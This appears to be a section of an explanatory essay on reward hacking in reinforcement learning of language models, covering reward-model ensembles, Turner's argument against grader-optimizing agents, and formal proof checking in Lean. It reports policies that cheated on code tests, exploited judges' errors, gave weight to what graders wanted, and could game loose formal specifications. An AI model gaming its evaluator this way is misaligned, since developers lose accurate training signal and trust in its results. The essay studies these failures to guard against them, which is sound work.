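A developer can also make the evaluator give low scores wherever its estimates are uncertain. This turns some overestimates into underestimates, which a search for high scores won't exploit. If the judge that overrates French answers gave 0 to every answer in an unfamiliar language, a policy would gain nothing by switching to French. But good French answers would also get 0, and so might an unusual but correct proof. This is a bigger drawback when the developer wants the policy to discover something new.

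The evaluator also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar outputs. A common method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between their scores as a warning. Some developers use the average score, and others subtract a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose each of four reward models overrates 1% of responses. If their errors are independent, all four overrate the same response only once in 100 million, and a policy would need 18.4 nats of KL divergence to write only such responses. But if half of each model's errors come from a flaw in the training data that all four share, all four overrate at least one response in 200, and 5.3 nats is enough. Adding more models trained on the same data would not help, because they would share the errors that the flaw causes.

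Real reward models share errors. Bukharin and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, ensembles slowed the exploitation of reward models but did not prevent it. In the table above, averaging several models reduced cheating on code from 56.9% to 40.6%, still more than 10 times the rate before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's limited success on such exploits to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data.

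Disagreement between reward models also predicts quality better for strange responses than for ordinary ones. When Bukharin and colleagues compared two reward models, the correlation between disagreement and response quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from their attacking policy. A penalty for disagreement can therefore help keep a policy away from gibberish, but near ordinary text it mostly adds noise.

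### Should an AI aim for a high score?

Turner argued in 2022 that the problem comes from building agents whose main aim is to get a high grade. Such an agent looks for the plan its grader would score highest, and the highest scores include the grader's worst overestimates. This is a case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the best-looking option to be overestimated, which gets worse as the number of options grows. Turner expects it to defeat graders for simple goals, such as making diamonds, as well as graders for human values.

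He compares two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. As the first child gets cleverer, he finds and exploits this flaw and many others in her judgment, while the second child has no reason to look for them.

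Turner's argument is about a trained agent's goals. He does not object to using a grader during training, and he objects to only some agents that compare plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun may slightly overestimate how fun it will be, but they aren't trying to find a plan that produces the highest possible estimate of fun.

Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, thought that Turner's objections applied mainly to simple graders that never change, cannot notice that a plan looks suspicious, and have to judge an enormous range of plans. He also argued that an agent that values diamonds directly faces the same problem in another form, because its idea of a diamond may differ from its programmer's. If it makes many objects that only it considers diamonds, it believes it has found a clever way to reach its goal, while the programmer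 sees it exploiting a loophole. The conflict is then between the agent and the programmer instead of between the agent and a grader. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and specified that he meant agents that optimize mainly or only for the grader's output.

It is a separate question whether training can produce the second kind of child. One commenter on LessWrong imagined an agent that finds a flaw in its own value estimates about every 100 training steps, where each flaw takes 50 steps to correct. During those steps, training strengthens the agent's habit of looking for flaws, and the correction then fixes the estimate without punishing the habit. Another commenter replied that habits that lead to real diamonds are rewarded all the time, so the habit of looking for flaws should gradually lose influence. The experiments by Højmark and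 colleagues on o3 are a reason not to rely on this, because later versions of that model gave more weight to what they believed the grader wanted.

Even if training produces an agent with no interest in its score, a fixed evaluator can still cause harm during training, because reinforcement learning strengthens overrated responses whatever the policy aims for. Turner's proposal would stop a capable agent from deliberately searching for the evaluator's errors, but developers would still need an evaluator good enough to teach the agent the right aims.

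### An evaluator with no errors to find

All of these proposals accept that the evaluator makes mistakes, whereas a formal proof checker is designed to make none. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the user writes a theorem and a fully detailed proof. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It accepts or rejects the proof without estimating how convincing the proof looks.

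If the kernel works correctly, no invalid proof can pass, so the overrated set is empty. The theorems about error regions then have no region to apply to. A tiny edit can still change the verdict, but the new verdict is also correct. Searching harder is safe too, because a search can get a proof accepted only by finding a valid one.

Lean passed a demanding test in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).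 Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks, along with a later 76,000-line version, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

A search for anything that Lean would accept could have found a bug in the checker instead of a proof. A bug might have been much easier to find, because mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for more than 160 years. The independent checks are strong evidence that this did not happen. The software could still have bugs, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written separately, and developers can fix it without retraining anything.

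The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If someone asked for two different natural numbers whose difference is 0, expecting that none exist, Lean would accept 2 − 3. A policy trained to prove as many statements as possible would learn to use such mismatches whenever they made a proof easier.

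The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library guards against a similar slip. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. This function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it a value there. The statement excludes 1 in case the assigned value creates a false zero. A mathematician can check a short statement like this, along with the definitions it relies on, without reading 17 million lines of proof. People wrote the statement before the proof existed, so the search could not choose an easier statement to prove.

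### How far can formal checking reach?

Formal checking also works for software if someone can state exactly what a program should do, but it is easy to leave something out. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a rule that a sorting program must return its items in increasing order. The rule also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For a web browser or an operating system, a complete statement could be very long, and mistakes in it would be hard to notice.

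Most developers rely on tests instead. A test also gives an exact verdict, but only on the inputs it tries. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the outputs of the policies that cheated on code did pass the tests, so the policies did not need to fool the test runner. The error was treating a few passed tests as proof that the code worked.

Nobody knows how to state formally what makes an essay, medical advice or a research plan good. A checker can verify parts of the work, such as whether the calculations are right and the quotations match their sources, but a learned judge has to assess the rest, and the policy can still exploit that judge's errors. Even in mathematics, Lean can establish that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting, so a policy rewarded for each new theorem could keep producing trivial ones.

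A language model could translate ordinary requests into formal statements, which would extend checking to many more tasks. But the translator would be a learned part of the evaluator. A policy that could influence the translation might steer it towards a statement that is easy to prove but doesn't capture what the user wanted. Having people approve each statement before the search begins would prevent this, as long as the statement is short enough for them to understand.
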